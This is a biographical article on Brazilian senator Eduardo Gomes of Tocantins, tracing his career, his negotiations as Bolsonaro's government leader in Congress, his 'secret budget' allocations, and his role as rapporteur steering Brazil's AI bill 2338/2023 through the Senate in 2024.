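# Eduardo Gomes, the Tocantins senator who was rapporteur of Brazil's AI bill

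## From the Palmas city council to the Senate, 1997 to 2018

Carlos Eduardo Torres Gomes (born 28 April 1966) is a Brazilian politician who has represented the state of Tocantins in the Federal Senate since 2019. Outside Brazil, he is known mostly as the rapporteur of the artificial intelligence bill (Bill 2338/2023), which the Senate passed on 10 December 2024. Earlier, he negotiated in Congress on behalf of President Jair Bolsonaro, and both men now belong to the Liberal Party (PL). He became vice-president of the Senate in February 2025, as the Tocantins news site Cleber Toledo reported, and won a second eight-year term in October 2026, according to Senado Notícias' *Tocantins reelege Eduardo Gomes e elege Alexandre Guimarães ao Senado* (2026). He shares his name with Eduardo Gomes (1896–1981), an air force brigadier who twice ran for president.

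### Tocantins and the Congress

Gomes is older than Tocantins, which the 1988 constitution created from the northern part of the state of Goiás. Its capital, Palmas, is a planned city founded in 1989. The state is still small. For the 2014 elections, the national electoral court, the Tribunal Superior Eleitoral, reported 1.48 million inhabitants in 139 municipalities, with 996,887 voters, in *Informações e dados estatísticos sobre as eleições 2014* (2014). Fewer than one voter in six lived in Palmas, so a candidate has to win a statewide race largely in the small towns.

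The National Congress has two houses, and a bill normally has to pass both. The Chamber of Deputies has 513 members, who serve four-year terms and are divided among the states roughly by population. Tocantins has eight (Tribunal Regional Eleitoral do Tocantins, 2025), the minimum for a state. The Senate is the better place for an ambitious politician from a small state, because every state has three senators, who serve eight-year terms. Tocantins therefore has as many senators as São Paulo, which has nearly thirty times as many people.

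The rapporteur (*relator*) is the legislator who does much of the work on a bill, studying it, negotiating changes and presenting the report and the text on which colleagues vote. A rapporteur can propose a few amendments or rewrite the whole bill as a substitute text (*substitutivo*), so the version that reaches the floor can differ considerably from the one its sponsor filed. The government leader in Congress is a sitting legislator who negotiates for the president in joint sessions of the two houses, which deal with the budget and presidential vetoes.

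Gomes has belonged to six parties, which is not remarkable in the Brazilian Congress. *Deputados Brasileiros*, the Chamber of Deputies' biographical directory for the 2007–2011 legislature, lists both Gomes and Edio Lopes, a deputy from Roraima who had held six elected mandates under five parties and was by then sitting for another. Edmar Moreira, of Minas Gerais, had belonged to five parties between 1990 and 2005 and had also spent time without one. Mergers account for some of this, and some deputies stayed put, such as Eduardo Valverde of Rondônia, who had been in the Workers' Party since 1985. But switching parties in Brazil is weak evidence that a politician's views have changed.

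### Palmas

Gomes was born in Estância, in the small northeastern state of Sergipe. By the age of about twenty, he was in what is now Tocantins. The Câmara dos Deputados lists him as municipal secretary of education and culture in the town of Xambioá from 1986 to 1988, when the area still belonged to Goiás. He then spent a year as secretary of culture in Araguaína. From 1989 to 1996 he was a chief of staff at the new state's legislative assembly. He also began a degree in agricultural engineering in Palmas but did not finish it.

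Gomes entered politics through appointed posts and spent ten years in them before holding elected office. The directory lists his occupation as businessman and civil servant. Senado Notícias' *Candidatos 2026, Tocantins* (2026) lists it as "public manager", which fits his record better.

He sat on the Palmas city council from 1997 to 2003. He had joined the PPB, a conservative party, in 1995. He moved to the PSB, the Brazilian Socialist Party, in 1997, and in 1999 to the PSDB, the Brazilian Social Democracy Party, which was then the party of President Fernando Henrique Cardoso. On paper he went from the right to the left and back to the centre in four years, though the labels probably meant much less than that in municipal politics. Parties evidently wanted him as an organiser. He ran the PSB's state organisation in 1998 and 1999, became president of the PSDB in Palmas as soon as he switched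 parties, and by 2001 was the PSDB's secretary-general for the whole state.

On the council he chaired the committee on constitution and justice and the committee on finance and budget, and he led the União do Tocantins bloc. He was also government leader from 1997 to 2000, a role he later held nationally for Bolsonaro, and for part of that time he was the city's secretary for *articulação*, or political liaison and deal-making. He then became president of the council. In Brazilian cities the council president stands in when the mayor and deputy mayor are both away or out of office, and Gomes served as interim mayor in 2002. He had meanwhile helped found a standing forum of the council presidents of Brazil's state capitals, and he travelled to its meetings in five other cities in 2001 and 2002, which was an easy way for a councillor from the country's newest state capital to become known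 elsewhere.

### Three terms as a deputy

Gomes entered the Chamber of Deputies in February 2003, a month after Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of the Workers' Party became president. The PSDB was now in opposition, and Gomes was one of its deputy leaders in the Chamber in 2003 and 2004.

In those first years he worked mainly on infrastructure, especially energy. He was first vice-president of the committee on mines and energy, sat on the Chamber's inquiry into the fuel sector, and was third vice-president of the special committee on a bill about regulatory agencies. He was a full member of the committee on public-private partnerships and chaired a cross-party caucus for national infrastructure. In 2005 he contributed a chapter on political changes in the industry to a book about Brazil's electricity sector. He also sat on two committees related to his earlier work as a city councillor, one on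 the number of councillors and another on how much municipalities may spend on their councils. The directory does not list him as a member of the Chamber's science and technology committee. Nothing in this part of his career points towards artificial intelligence, though his work on regulatory agencies dealt with how the state should supervise an industry, which any AI law also has to settle.

DIAP, a research and lobbying body maintained by Brazilian trade unions, publishes a yearly list of the most influential members of Congress. In both 2004 and 2005 DIAP, which had no obvious reason to flatter a PSDB deputy, named Gomes as a parliamentarian on the rise.

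Gomes's influence showed mostly in the running of the Chamber. He became Third Secretary in February 2005, which put him on its seven-member governing board. On 1 February 2011, at the start of his third term, he was elected to a two-year term as First Secretary, the officer in charge of the Chamber's administration. Lourenço (2011), in *New board of directors takes office in Chamber of Deputies*, reports that he received 474 votes in a house of 513. Parties settle most of these posts among themselves beforehand, and this one belonged to the PSDB, so the vote shows that his own party was united behind him and that hardly anyone else objected, not that 474 deputies had weighed him against a rival. By contrast, another party, the PP, could not agree on its nominee for second vice-president that day, and the winner was elected by 288 votes to 211.

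Gomes presided and spoke when the Chamber marked the twentieth anniversary of Tocantins (Câmara dos Deputados, *Sessão Solene de 03/11/2008*, 2008).

Of his legislative work, Gomes has singled out the University of Maturity (*Universidade da Maturidade*, or UMA), a programme for older people at the Federal University of Tocantins. In a statement issued two days after an election and published by Cleber Toledo in October 2018, he said that it began with a "project" of his as a federal deputy and had since spread to other states. This is his own account, and he did not explain whether the project was a bill, a grant of federal money or something looser. He also recalled Law 12,287, on the teaching of regional culture in schools, which he said bears the name of his father, José Gomes Sobrinho. Gomes's own interest in culture went back to Xambioá and Araguaína, where it had been his first portfolio.

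In 2014 Gomes ran for the Senate. Only one of the state's three seats was open, and the incumbent, the rancher and farm leader Kátia Abreu of the PMDB, kept it, according to Congresso em Foco, a news site that covers Congress. Cleber Toledo later described the race as exciting and her margin over Gomes as minimal. Gomes's third term as a deputy ended at the start of 2015, and he held no elected office for the next four years.

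### The 2018 election

Senate elections alternate between one and two seats per state, and in 2018 each state elected two senators. By then Gomes belonged to Solidariedade (SD), a party founded in 2013.

The Superior Electoral Court had removed Tocantins's governor and vice-governor for abuse of economic power in the 2014 campaign. Mauro Carlesse, the president of the legislative assembly, took over and then won a special election with 75% of the vote against Vicentinho Alves, a senator whose term was ending. Before the October vote, the journalist Toledo, who edits the site named after him, wrote that Carlesse's group was considering letting each allied party run its own Senate candidate, so that Solidariedade could run Gomes alongside the governor. César Halum, a federal deputy who wanted a Senate seat himself, disliked the idea. Toledo called the alliance a Noah's ark and doubted it would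 be easy to hold together.

Halum and Gomes both ran, and Gomes came first. These are the main results that Cleber Toledo published once the count was complete:

| Candidate | Party | Votes | Share of valid votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eduardo Gomes | SD | 248,358 | 19.48% |
| Irajá Abreu | PSD | 214,355 | 16.82% |
| César Halum | PRB | 184,235 | 14.45% |
| Vicentinho Alves (incumbent) | PR | 176,012 | 13.81% |
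| Ataídes Oliveira (incumbent) | PSDB | 170,012 | 13.34% |
| Paulo Mourão | PT | 137,654 | 10.80% |
| Antônio Jorge | PSL | 66,089 | 5.18% |
| Farlei Meyer | PSL | 65,676 | 5.15% |

Gomes won his seat with 19% of the valid votes, in an election where each voter could cast two. There were about 1.27 million valid votes, more than the state's entire electorate four years earlier. If everyone used both votes, roughly 39% of voters chose Gomes; if many used only one, the figure is somewhat lower. Both incumbents lost. The second seat went to Irajá Abreu, whose mother had beaten Gomes in 2014 and was still in the Senate.

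The two candidates at the bottom of the table ran for the PSL, Bolsonaro's party in 2018. They got about 5% each, even as Bolsonaro won the presidency. Gomes ran for a different party and comfortably beat them both.

Candidates for the Brazilian Senate run with two alternates (*suplentes*), who take the seat if the senator goes on leave or gives it up. Senate records list José Wilson Siqueira Campos as Gomes's first alternate. He was a former governor and the politician most closely associated with the creation of Tocantins. He had also helped write the 1988 constitution, as Congresso em Foco noted when he temporarily took the seat in 2019. Gomes was then on leave to serve as a secretary in Carlesse's state government. On election day in 2018, Siqueira Campos was in hospital in São Paulo, recovering from surgery. Gomes thanked him and said he would be the first champion of a new state to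 return to Congress and account for it.

Gomes made practical, local promises in his post-election statement. He wanted trains to run on the idle stretch of railway between Porto Nacional, near Palmas, and Anápolis in Goiás, though the published statement mistakenly says the line should carry nothing. He wanted a second carriageway on the BR-153, the highway from Belém to Brasília, between Goiânia and the northern border of Tocantins. He also promised more money for regional artists and for the University of Maturity, a centre for people with Down syndrome, and a task force in his office to help the Apaes, local associations that serve people with intellectual disabilities, with accounting errors that can make them lose public funds. He mentioned technology once, in a phrase about more support for research, science and technology.

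The longest-lasting of these promises was probably that any mayor or councillor looking for funds would find help in Gomes's office. He said that most of the state's city councillors had carried his proposals to the voters, and he called the councillor the politician closest to the people. Senators secure such funds largely through budget amendments, which are items of federal spending that legislators direct, often to their own states, and are separate from amendments to a bill. How much funding a legislator can secure this way depends a good deal on his standing with the government of the day.

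## Bolsonaro's government leader in Congress, 2019 to 2022

Gomes ran for the Senate in 2018 with Solidariedade and won, but he moved to the MDB, the Brazilian Democratic Movement, about a week before the new Senate met on 1 February 2019. Congresso em Foco counted seven senators who changed parties between winning their seats and taking them up. The MDB was the largest party in the Senate, with 13 senators, and probably attracted Gomes because a big party can offer a newcomer better posts. By July he was Second Secretary of the Senate, an office on its governing board, according to the minutes in Senado Federal's *124ª Sessão Não Deliberativa* (2019).

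### Six weeks away

Gomes began his leave from the Senate on 15 July 2019, when he announced that he would become Carlesse's secretary of government. Siqueira Campos was sworn in to replace him the next day, at the age of 90. Congresso em Foco reported that Siqueira Campos had thought his political career was over. In his first speech, he called for at least 20 new Brazilian states. The Senate's president, Davi Alcolumbre, turned the swearing-in into a special session. The mayor of Palmas, Cinthia Ribeiro, called Gomes's decision a beautiful gesture, and Siqueira Campos's son, himself a former senator, said he could never fully repay it.

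Gomes was back in Congress by 27 August, when he presented a report to the joint budget committee on a bill to reallocate about R$3 billion of federal spending. Opposition deputies tried to delay the vote, and some complained that money for research grants was about to run out. Gomes rejected 242 amendments and the committee left his text unchanged, according to Informe Manaus (2019). His leave to run a state department had lasted only six weeks. It looks mainly like a way of giving Siqueira Campos a last stint in Congress, and when Gomes announced it, he spoke much more about the former governor than about the job.

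### Replacing Joice Hasselmann

The leadership fell vacant because of a quarrel in the PSL, which was Bolsonaro's party at the time but not Gomes's. By October 2019 the party had split between Bolsonaro's supporters and those of its president, Luciano Bivar. Bolsonaro's side wanted his son Eduardo to lead the party's deputies. Joice Hasselmann, a São Paulo deputy and then government leader in Congress, would not support this, and Bolsonaro removed her, as Congresso em Foco reported in *Senador do MDB substitui Joice como líder do governo no Congresso*. In a note, the presidential spokesman said only that the president had the right to choose his leaders.

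Gomes said he learned on Thursday 17 October, when Bolsonaro called him to the palace, that he would replace her. He was already one of the government's deputy leaders in the Senate. In Congresso em Foco's *Crise do PSL não deve afetar pauta, diz novo líder do governo* (2019), he described the new job as a continuation of that work, which meant following the government's bills, supplying information, being available to talk, and getting things passed. He expected the PSL to sort out its own crisis and thought it was too late in the year to pass a tax reform.

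Gomes had run against Bolsonaro's party in 2018 and was not an obvious loyalist. But he knew the government's agenda and had no part in the PSL feud, and both probably mattered more to the president that October than a long record of support.

He kept the post until Bolsonaro's term ended. His fellow Tocantins senator Irajá Abreu later put his tenure at three years and three months, according to the politics column Coluna do CT. Gomes gives the same figure, which rounds up by about two weeks. In early 2021 he also sought the Senate vice-presidency on Rodrigo Pacheco's ticket, but gave up when the MDB chose Senator Veneziano Vital do Rêgo instead, Congresso em Foco reported.

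### Two negotiations

Congress needs 257 deputies and 41 senators to overturn a presidential veto, and if the first house to vote upholds it, the other does not vote. The government can therefore preserve a veto by keeping its opponents from getting the required votes in either house. Gomes bargained over vetoes in batches. Minutes of one joint session, published by the Senado Federal, record an agreement to uphold a veto on a bill about blood products for public health patients and overturn another on recognising the profession of historian. The session would then consider together a group of vetoes that party leaders had agreed on with Gomes.

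The 2020 budget was harder, because Congress and the president were fighting over who decided where federal money went. Congress had been requiring the government to pay for more of the amendments legislators made to the budget. In November 2019, a month after Gomes took over, party leaders agreed to overturn some of Bolsonaro's vetoes on the subject, but Congress upheld them. In December, legislators passed a bill that restored the vetoed rules, according to Congresso em Foco's *Congresso aprova projeto que reintroduz itens vetados na LDO* (2019). The bill included mandatory payment for amendments by the budget's general rapporteur, the legislator who writes its final text. Bolsonaro vetoed parts of that bill too.

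By February 2020 the government and Congress were arguing over R$42.6 billion, including R$26 billion in rapporteur amendments. The government was willing to let legislators set priorities, but it did not want a 90-day deadline for releasing the money. Gomes called for a compromise. In Congresso em Foco's *Governo negocia com Congresso manter parte dos vetos a orçamento impositivo* (2020), he said that a mandatory budget had to be introduced gradually because an overnight change would be fiscally irresponsible. He thought it reasonable to veto the deadline, and wanted Congress to oversee the budget while the government carried it out.

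On 4 March the Chamber upheld the veto, with only two deputies voting to overturn it, so the Senate did not need to vote. The margin overstates the government's strength, because the government had sent Congress three bills the day before as its side of a deal. The bills divided about R$30 billion that the budget rapporteur would otherwise have controlled. The executive would get R$15 billion, the Chamber R$10 billion and the Senate R$5 billion, according to Congresso em Foco's *Congresso mantém veto de Bolsonaro ao orçamento impositivo*. Bolsonaro denied on social media that he had negotiated over the money. One of the bills, which set general rules for mandatory spending, passed on 2 April by 441 votes to 1 in the Chamber and 78 to 0 in the Senate, according to Congresso em Foco's *Congresso vota regulamentação do orçamento impositivo*.

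Jornal do Tocantins' *Congresso Nacional mantém veto presidencial sobre a LDO* names Alcolumbre and Luiz Eduardo Ramos, the minister in charge of relations with Congress, as the main negotiators, so Gomes should not get too much credit for this.

He was more clearly in charge that November, in a dispute over payroll tax. Companies in 17 sectors, including construction, transport and call centres, could pay between 1% and 4.5% of their gross revenue instead of a social security contribution of 20% of payroll. In June, Congress voted to extend this relief for a year beyond its end date of 31 December 2020, but Bolsonaro vetoed the extension. His economy minister, Paulo Guedes, wanted to cut payroll taxes for every sector and fund the cut with a new tax. Government leaders put off the vote on the veto for months while they waited for his plan, which never came, according to Jornal do Tocantins'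 *Câmara derruba veto de Bolsonaro à prorrogação da desoneração da folha* (2020).

On 3 November the government admitted that it lacked the votes to uphold the veto. Gomes called and ran a virtual meeting of party leaders, who agreed to let Congress overturn it and to keep some others. The next day the Chamber overturned it by 430 votes to 33 and the Senate by 64 to 2, according to the tax lawyer Vivian Casanova (2020) in *Desoneração sobre a folha de pagamento permanecerá até 2021*. In exchange the government kept, among others, its veto on widening a benefit for poor elderly or disabled people. The same vetoed bill would have let single fathers draw a double share of emergency pandemic aid, Congresso em Foco reported.

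The extension cost 6 billion reais, about $1.1 billion at the time, according to Bloomberg's *Brazil Congress Overturns Bolsonaro Tax Veto in Jab at Austerity* (2020). The article reported that government leaders had stopped opposing the extension to protect other reform bills. Gomes, who could not have prevented the defeat, called the measure necessary but not easy, because the government was giving up revenue without a secure replacement.

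### The "secret budget"

Gomes admitted that releasing funds helped win legislators over to the government, because those with more access ended up getting what they asked for, according to a news summary in Folha Vitória. He also promised to restore money for education, health and the census in later bills if Congress first passed the 2021 budget.

The most disputed money was in the rapporteur amendments. These were a minor tool before Bolsonaro's government, but between 2020 and 2022 they became the main way Congress expanded its control over spending (Nexo, 2024). Legislators asked for shares of the money, but their names and the places that received it were not made public. Journalists called it the "secret budget", and critics accused the president's office of using it to buy votes.

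The left-wing party PSOL took the matter to the Supreme Court. On 5 November 2021 Justice Rosa Weber suspended spending on that year's rapporteur amendments and gave Congress and the executive 30 days to publish the documents behind the 2020 and 2021 amendments. Four days later a majority of the court backed her, according to Tudo em Dia (2021).

The Senate's lawyers had asked the court to lift the order, arguing in Senado Federal's *ADPF 854 manifestação do Senado* (2021) that judges should not suspend spending that Congress had approved, and that a halt would damage public works already under way. They also argued that a budget rapporteur did not have to give reasons for an amendment. They defended the system as a way for Congress to influence spending in line with the government's base of support and the needs of legislators' voters. Critics were alleging something similar, but the lawyers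 considered it normal coalition politics.

Gomes's share came out in May 2022, when the Senate sent the court letters from 340 deputies and 64 senators. They showed that he had directed R$243.3 million over the two years, the fifth-largest amount in the ranking that Congresso em Foco's *Os vips do orçamento secreto* (2022) drew from them:

| Legislator | Position | Amount, 2020–2021 (R$ million) |
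|---|---|---|
| Márcio Bittar | Budget rapporteur | 467.9 |
| Eliane Nogueira | Senator, mother of Bolsonaro's chief of staff | 399.2 |
| Arthur Lira | President of the Chamber | about 357 |
| Fernando Bezerra Coelho | Government leader in the Senate until 2021 | 256.5 |
| Eduardo Gomes | Government leader in Congress | 243.3 |
| Daniella Ribeiro | PP leader in the Senate, 2019–2021 | 204.8 |

If all the money Gomes directed went to Tocantins, it came to roughly R$150 per inhabitant. The list fits the charge that the government rewarded its friends, but holding a powerful office seems to have mattered too. Pacheco, by then president of the Senate, ranked ninth with R$180.3 million, although he broke with the government in 2021. The ranking is based on what legislators declared in their letters, which was less than R$11 billion of the R$36.4 billion released, so others may have directed more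 than Gomes without declaring it.

Later in 2022 the Supreme Court ruled the secret budget unconstitutional, which ended rapporteur amendments, as the public spending watchdog Transparência Brasil recounts in *Opacidade nas emendas de comissão*. The court did not judge the legislators who had used these amendments.

Gomes openly campaigned on federal spending in his state. In an August 2022 campaign video reported by Coluna do CT, he reminded voters of R$500 million that Codevasf, a federal development company, had invested in Tocantins. He also mentioned Calha Norte, a defence ministry programme that pays for local public works. He had helped to enlarge Codevasf. According to minutes published by the Senado Federal, a speaker at a later session praised his work as government leader in getting a law passed and signed that extended the company to five more states.

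He kept directing money to Tocantins after Bolsonaro left office. *Senador Eduardo Gomes garante investimentos em infraestrutura e saúde para municípios tocantinenses*, an admiring article in Coluna do CT, credits him with about R$12 million for the town of Formoso do Araguaia in 2023.

### The Liberal Party and the 2022 campaign

On 27 March 2022 the president of the PL, Valdemar Costa Neto, announced that Gomes was leaving the MDB to join the party. Bolsonaro had joined the PL four months earlier. Congresso em Foco reported that two of his ministers also joined at the March event, which the party held to strengthen its base for the October elections. The minutes in Senado Federal's *51ª Sessão Especial* (2022) list Gomes under the PL by 16 May.

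In a pre-campaign interview with Coluna do CT, Gomes, by then in his sixth party, explained why he would not run for governor. He described his political choices that year in terms of friendship, loyalty and coherence, and said people could expect anything from him except a handbrake turn that put him on one platform one day and a different one the next. Because he was discussing the governor's race, his remarks are only indirect evidence of why he changed parties.

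The electoral advantages are clearer. When Bolsonaro joined the PL, he named Gomes as a competitive candidate for governor of Tocantins, according to Congresso em Foco's *Bolsonaro e PL selam casamento de conveniências em clima de pré-campanha*. Gomes later made a practical case for the party in Coluna do CT's *Gomes está convencido de 2º turno* (2022). He predicted that the PL would elect the most deputies, which would give its local candidates more television time and campaign money in the 2024 municipal elections.

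Instead of running, Gomes chaired the PL in Tocantins and coordinated the campaign for governor of Ronaldo Dimas, a former two-term mayor of Araguaína and a friend of 35 years. Many local leaders were reluctant to back Dimas. Gomes blamed this partly on what he called political bullying and partly on the mayors' dependence on the state government, which made it risky to oppose the governor. Even Gomes's own candidate for the Senate, Dorinha Seabra, said she could not yet choose a candidate for governor.

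Gomes responded by offering the mayors money of their own. He asked Dimas for a public "commitment of honour" to the towns, and on 4 August Dimas published an open letter promising them 2.5% of the state budget for investment, with at least R$3 million a year for each. Gomes said the letter was his commitment too. He had made the same appeal to mayors and councillors in 2018, but this time it did not work. He had predicted a second round, but the governor, Wanderlei Barbosa, won in the first.

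Bolsonaro lost the presidency to Lula the same month, which put Gomes in opposition for the first time since he had entered the Senate. He was a mild opponent. In a 2023 interview with the newspaper *O Globo*, summarised by Coluna do CT, he blamed Lula's difficulties in Congress more on unclear plans than on poor negotiating, and said every new government needs time to adapt. He spoke more firmly about Bolsonaro, whom the electoral court had barred from running. He noted that Lula had once been ineligible too, and argued that each new challenge to Bolsonaro helped keep him politically alive.

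Gomes said he had not sought out Lula but talked constantly with people in Congress. Opposition legislators had supported him in several votes when he was government leader, so he found it natural to get on with Lula's government leaders. He described himself as someone who worked where the two sides could agree. As rapporteur of the AI bill, he would need votes from both.

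## How Gomes became rapporteur and got the AI bill through the Senate

Gomes was working on AI legislation two years before the AI bill was introduced. On 25 May 2021, while he was Bolsonaro's government leader in Congress, he became floor rapporteur of an earlier AI bill, according to Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 872, de 2021* (2021). Veneziano Vital do Rêgo, his colleague and recent rival in the MDB, sponsored it. Colleagues filed 17 amendments by the following afternoon, and the bill came off the agenda. Gomes and other senators then asked for a debate with outside guests, which the Senate held in July.

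The Chamber of Deputies meanwhile passed its own AI bill, sponsored by the deputy Eduardo Bismarck. In February 2022 Pacheco, as president of the Senate, appointed a commission of jurists to draft a substitute text for the pending bills. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge on the Superior Court of Justice, chaired it, and Laura Schertel Mendes, a law professor in Brasília, was its rapporteur. The commission heard more than 50 experts and received over a hundred written submissions. When Mendes presented the final report on 1 December 2022, she thanked Pacheco and Gomes for conceiving the commission, according to the minutes in Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2022). Another of the jurists, Fabrício da Mota Alves, gave Gomes similar credit at a hearing the next year. Both had reason to be polite to Gomes, but their claim is plausible because he was already rapporteur of one of the bills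 that the commission had to rewrite.

The jurists' draft gave anyone affected by an AI system the right to know they were dealing with one, to get an explanation of a decision and to contest it. It also put duties on companies, with stricter duties for riskier systems. The draft banned a few "excessive risk" uses, such as state scoring of citizens by their social behaviour. It allowed a longer list of "high risk" uses, including hiring, credit scoring and medical diagnosis, under stricter rules. Before putting a system on the market, its provider had to make a preliminary assessment, which mostly meant checking whether the system was on the list. Pacheco filed the AI bill on 3 May 2023. The minutes published as Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2023) record Mendes's later explanation that the bill was the jurists' draft.

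### The appointment

The Senate created its temporary committee on artificial intelligence on 15 August 2023 at Pacheco's request. The committee first met the next day, for 18 minutes. Members elected Carlos Viana, a senator from Minas Gerais, as chair by acclamation, and Marcos Pontes, a former astronaut who had been Bolsonaro's science minister, as vice-chair. Viana then announced that, under an earlier agreement, the rapporteur would be Gomes, who was just arriving (Senado Federal, *Notas Taquigráficas*, 2023). In his speech of thanks, Gomes mistakenly credited the jurists' report to a friend on the Senate's communications staff, then asked for the floor again to correct the name to Mendes.

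The official dates differ slightly. A committee note dated 17 August records that the chair designated Gomes, while Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023), the official record of the bill, shows that he received it on 23 August. Viana probably named him on the 16th, and the paperwork followed.

Neither Viana nor Gomes gave a reason for the choice at the meeting, and no other source gives one, so any explanation is inference. The simplest is continuity, since Gomes had been rapporteur of Vital do Rêgo's bill until the end of 2022 and the Senate had just joined that bill to Pacheco's. Party balance may also have counted, because Lula's government wanted the bill and a rapporteur from the PL could reassure the right. His record as a negotiator probably helped. In April 2024 Orlando Silva, a deputy from the Communist Party of Brazil, said Gomes could tie a knot in a drop of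 water while wearing boxing gloves, and praised the agreements he had produced as government leader.

### Hearings and a first text

The committee had 120 days. On 2 October 2023 Gomes requested a series of hearings, and the committee approved the request two days later and held seven hearings under it between 17 and 31 October, according to Senado Federal's *Requerimento da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil n° 4* (2023). Subjects included the jurists' report, foreign models of regulation, elections and disinformation, and cybercrime. The speakers included regulators, academics, software trade associations, a European Commission official and an Indigenous leader from the Xingu region. The 25 October hearing dealt partly with the labour market, but no trade union was on its list of speakers.

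Other requests added three more hearings, the last on 1 November. Pontes filed his own complete substitute text later that month. The 120 days ran out in December, and the committee approved the first of several extensions to its deadline.

On 24 April 2024 Gomes presented a preliminary text and invited comments until 8 May. He called it a synthesis of the Chamber's bill and Pacheco's, stressed that it was not a formal report, and wanted critics to respond before he committed himself. Alexandre Padilha, the minister who handled Lula's relations with Congress, attended the meeting, as did three deputies who had worked on AI legislation in the Chamber. Gomes said the Senate and the federal government had developed the text together under Padilha's coordination.

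In his speech, recorded in Senado Federal's *Ata da 15ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial* (2024), Gomes individually thanked those who had been lobbying him. Health insurers, pharmacies, banks, financial technology firms, retailers and software companies had persuaded him to use the regulators that Brazil already had. He credited both the National Confederation of Industry and a coalition of digital rights groups, Coalizão Direitos na Rede, for a new chapter on promoting innovation. The culture ministry had helped strengthen protection for artists and journalists, which he thought was too timid in earlier proposals.

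### From June to November

Gomes filed his first formal report, with a substitute text, on 7 June. The committee cancelled its meeting planned for 12 June, and he presented a new version on 18 June. Two senators, Fabiano Contarato and Weverton, then asked for time to study it, and Viana granted this to the whole committee. Three more hearings followed on 1–3 July. The singers Marisa Monte and Roberto Frejat appeared at the last one, alongside representatives of Google and the banking federation. Gomes read a revised version on 4 July, but on 9 July the opposition senator Marcos Rogério filed requests to postpone both the debate and the vote, and the committee postponed the bill.

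It stayed there for more than four months. The committee held one hearing in that time, on self-regulation, with speakers from an American technology trade association and the industry confederation. Viana, who was running for mayor of Belo Horizonte that year, was on leave for much of the period, and October's municipal elections took up much of politicians' attention. The news outlet Brasil de Fato reported that the industry confederation, Google and Meta were also resisting the bill.

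The committee met again on 28 November, when Gomes read out a further version. He counted 470 days since its first meeting, with five extensions, 149 amendments and more than 2,000 pages of contributions from the public. In April he had spoken of more than 140 hearings, but the Senado Federal record of the bill lists only 14 from start to finish. Even so, nearly everyone with an interest in the bill probably had a chance to speak to him.

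### What changed

The November version was easier on companies than the jurists' draft. It made the preliminary assessment a good practice rather than a requirement, and offered providers incentives to do it. Gomes also accepted an amendment by Senator Izalci Lucas that removed large scale as a criterion for classing a system as high risk. He argued that most AI systems are trained on large amounts of data, so the criterion could have heavily burdened many of them. At the request of Pontes, Rogério and Laércio Oliveira, he dropped the requirement for companies to have a designated officer for AI. These explanations come from the minutes in Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2024).

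Making the assessment voluntary was probably Gomes's largest concession on risk, though he did not name anyone who had asked for it. The stricter duties for high-risk systems remained, but without a compulsory assessment, a company can more easily overlook that its system is on the high-risk list, and the regulator has to find out for itself.

He changed his position less on supervision. The jurists had proposed a central authority to coordinate the existing sector agencies, and Gomes kept that design throughout. In April he said that the Central Bank was best placed to regulate AI in finance, and Anatel, the telecommunications agency, in telecommunications. The regulated industries wanted this. The government wanted the coordinator to be the ANPD, the national data protection authority. Gomes liked the idea, provided that the government reorganised and strengthened the agency first, and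 his April text left the choice to the executive.

By November the text named the ANPD as coordinator. Gomes still said that the agency needed investment and perhaps a different structure, but he now offered this as advice to the government instead of a condition. He had given the government the regulator it wanted and let industries keep the agencies they knew, but the text relied on an authority that he considered too weak for the job. The version that the Senate approved in December kept the ANPD as coordinator and the preliminary assessment voluntary.

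Workers did less well. In April Gomes said the text had a special focus on them, and he spoke of education, training and how AI could improve health and safety at work. A lawyer for the CUT, Brazil's largest trade union federation, finally addressed the committee on 2 July. Gomes described 13 main features of the November text before turning to individual amendments. They included copyright, data centres and the protection of children and the elderly, but none was about workers. He also listed the groups whose concerns the committee had considered, from banks to voice actors, without mentioning unions.

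Data Privacy Brasil, a research and advocacy organisation, backed the November text but regretted what workers had lost in it. Its founding director, Bruno Bioni, had been one of the jurists, and Gomes had thanked him by name in April. It is hard to tell who asked for the cuts, though business groups had the clearest interest in them and had pressed for a lighter bill in general.

On 28 November, Gomes answered his critics in general terms. He said that consensus did not require unanimity and that the committee had considered every criticism it received. He also pointed out that the bill still faced votes in committee, on the floor and in the Chamber, where legislators could settle the remaining points. His account of the procedure was fair, but it did not justify the losses for workers.

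### The December deal

The hardest dispute was over information integrity, the idea that AI should not spread or amplify falsehoods. In April Gomes had firmly supported it, saying the text included duties to prevent fake news, hatred and violence from wearing down Brazilian democracy. He also called children's dependence on AI systems a public health problem. His position was close to the government's and awkward for a senator from Bolsonaro's party, where many regard rules on disinformation as censorship. At the committee's first meeting, Viana had already said that legislation on social networks was no "censorship law".

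In November Gomes tied information integrity to freedom of expression and said that classifying a system as high risk should take both into account. The committee planned to vote on 3 December, a year later than first intended, but government and opposition senators objected to parts of the text. Gomes gave the two sides 48 hours to state their positions, according to Congresso em Foco's *Comissão do Senado adia mais uma vez votação de regulação*.

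On Thursday 5 December, the committee approved the bill by symbolic vote, in which individual members' votes are not recorded. Brasil de Fato reported that a deal between the government and the opposition had made this possible, and that Gomes had removed some passages to get it. The two sides had disagreed over requirements for AI systems to respect information integrity and combat disinformation.

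The bill's official record also gives some idea of when Gomes gave ground. These are the numbers of amendments he accepted in each version:

| Version (2024) | Amendments filed by then | Accepted in full | Accepted in part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 June | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| 18 June | 99 | 16 | 13 |
| 4 July | 129 | 21 | 20 |
| 28 November | 149 | 26 | 29 |
| 5 December | 198 | 27 | 57 |

The count is a crude measure, because amendments vary widely in importance and one of those he accepted only renumbered some articles. But the number accepted in part almost doubled in the last week. In the same week he downgraded four amendments from full to partial acceptance, two of them by Contarato and Rogério Carvalho, both from Lula's Workers' Party (PT). Gomes made only one change to the list between the Tuesday when the committee postponed its vote and the Thursday when it approved the bill. He accepted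 in full an amendment by Marcos Rogério, who had tried to postpone the vote in July, so the final concession seems to have gone to the opposition.

What the government got in return is less obvious. It had its preferred regulator, and it probably judged that a weaker bill was better than another postponement. Pacheco's term as president of the Senate would end in February 2025, and his successor might have cared less about the subject. Government senators helped to hurry the bill along. Carvalho and Randolfe Rodrigues each made one of the two requests for urgent treatment on the floor. Rodrigues then had Gomes's old job of government leader in Congress, under Lula.

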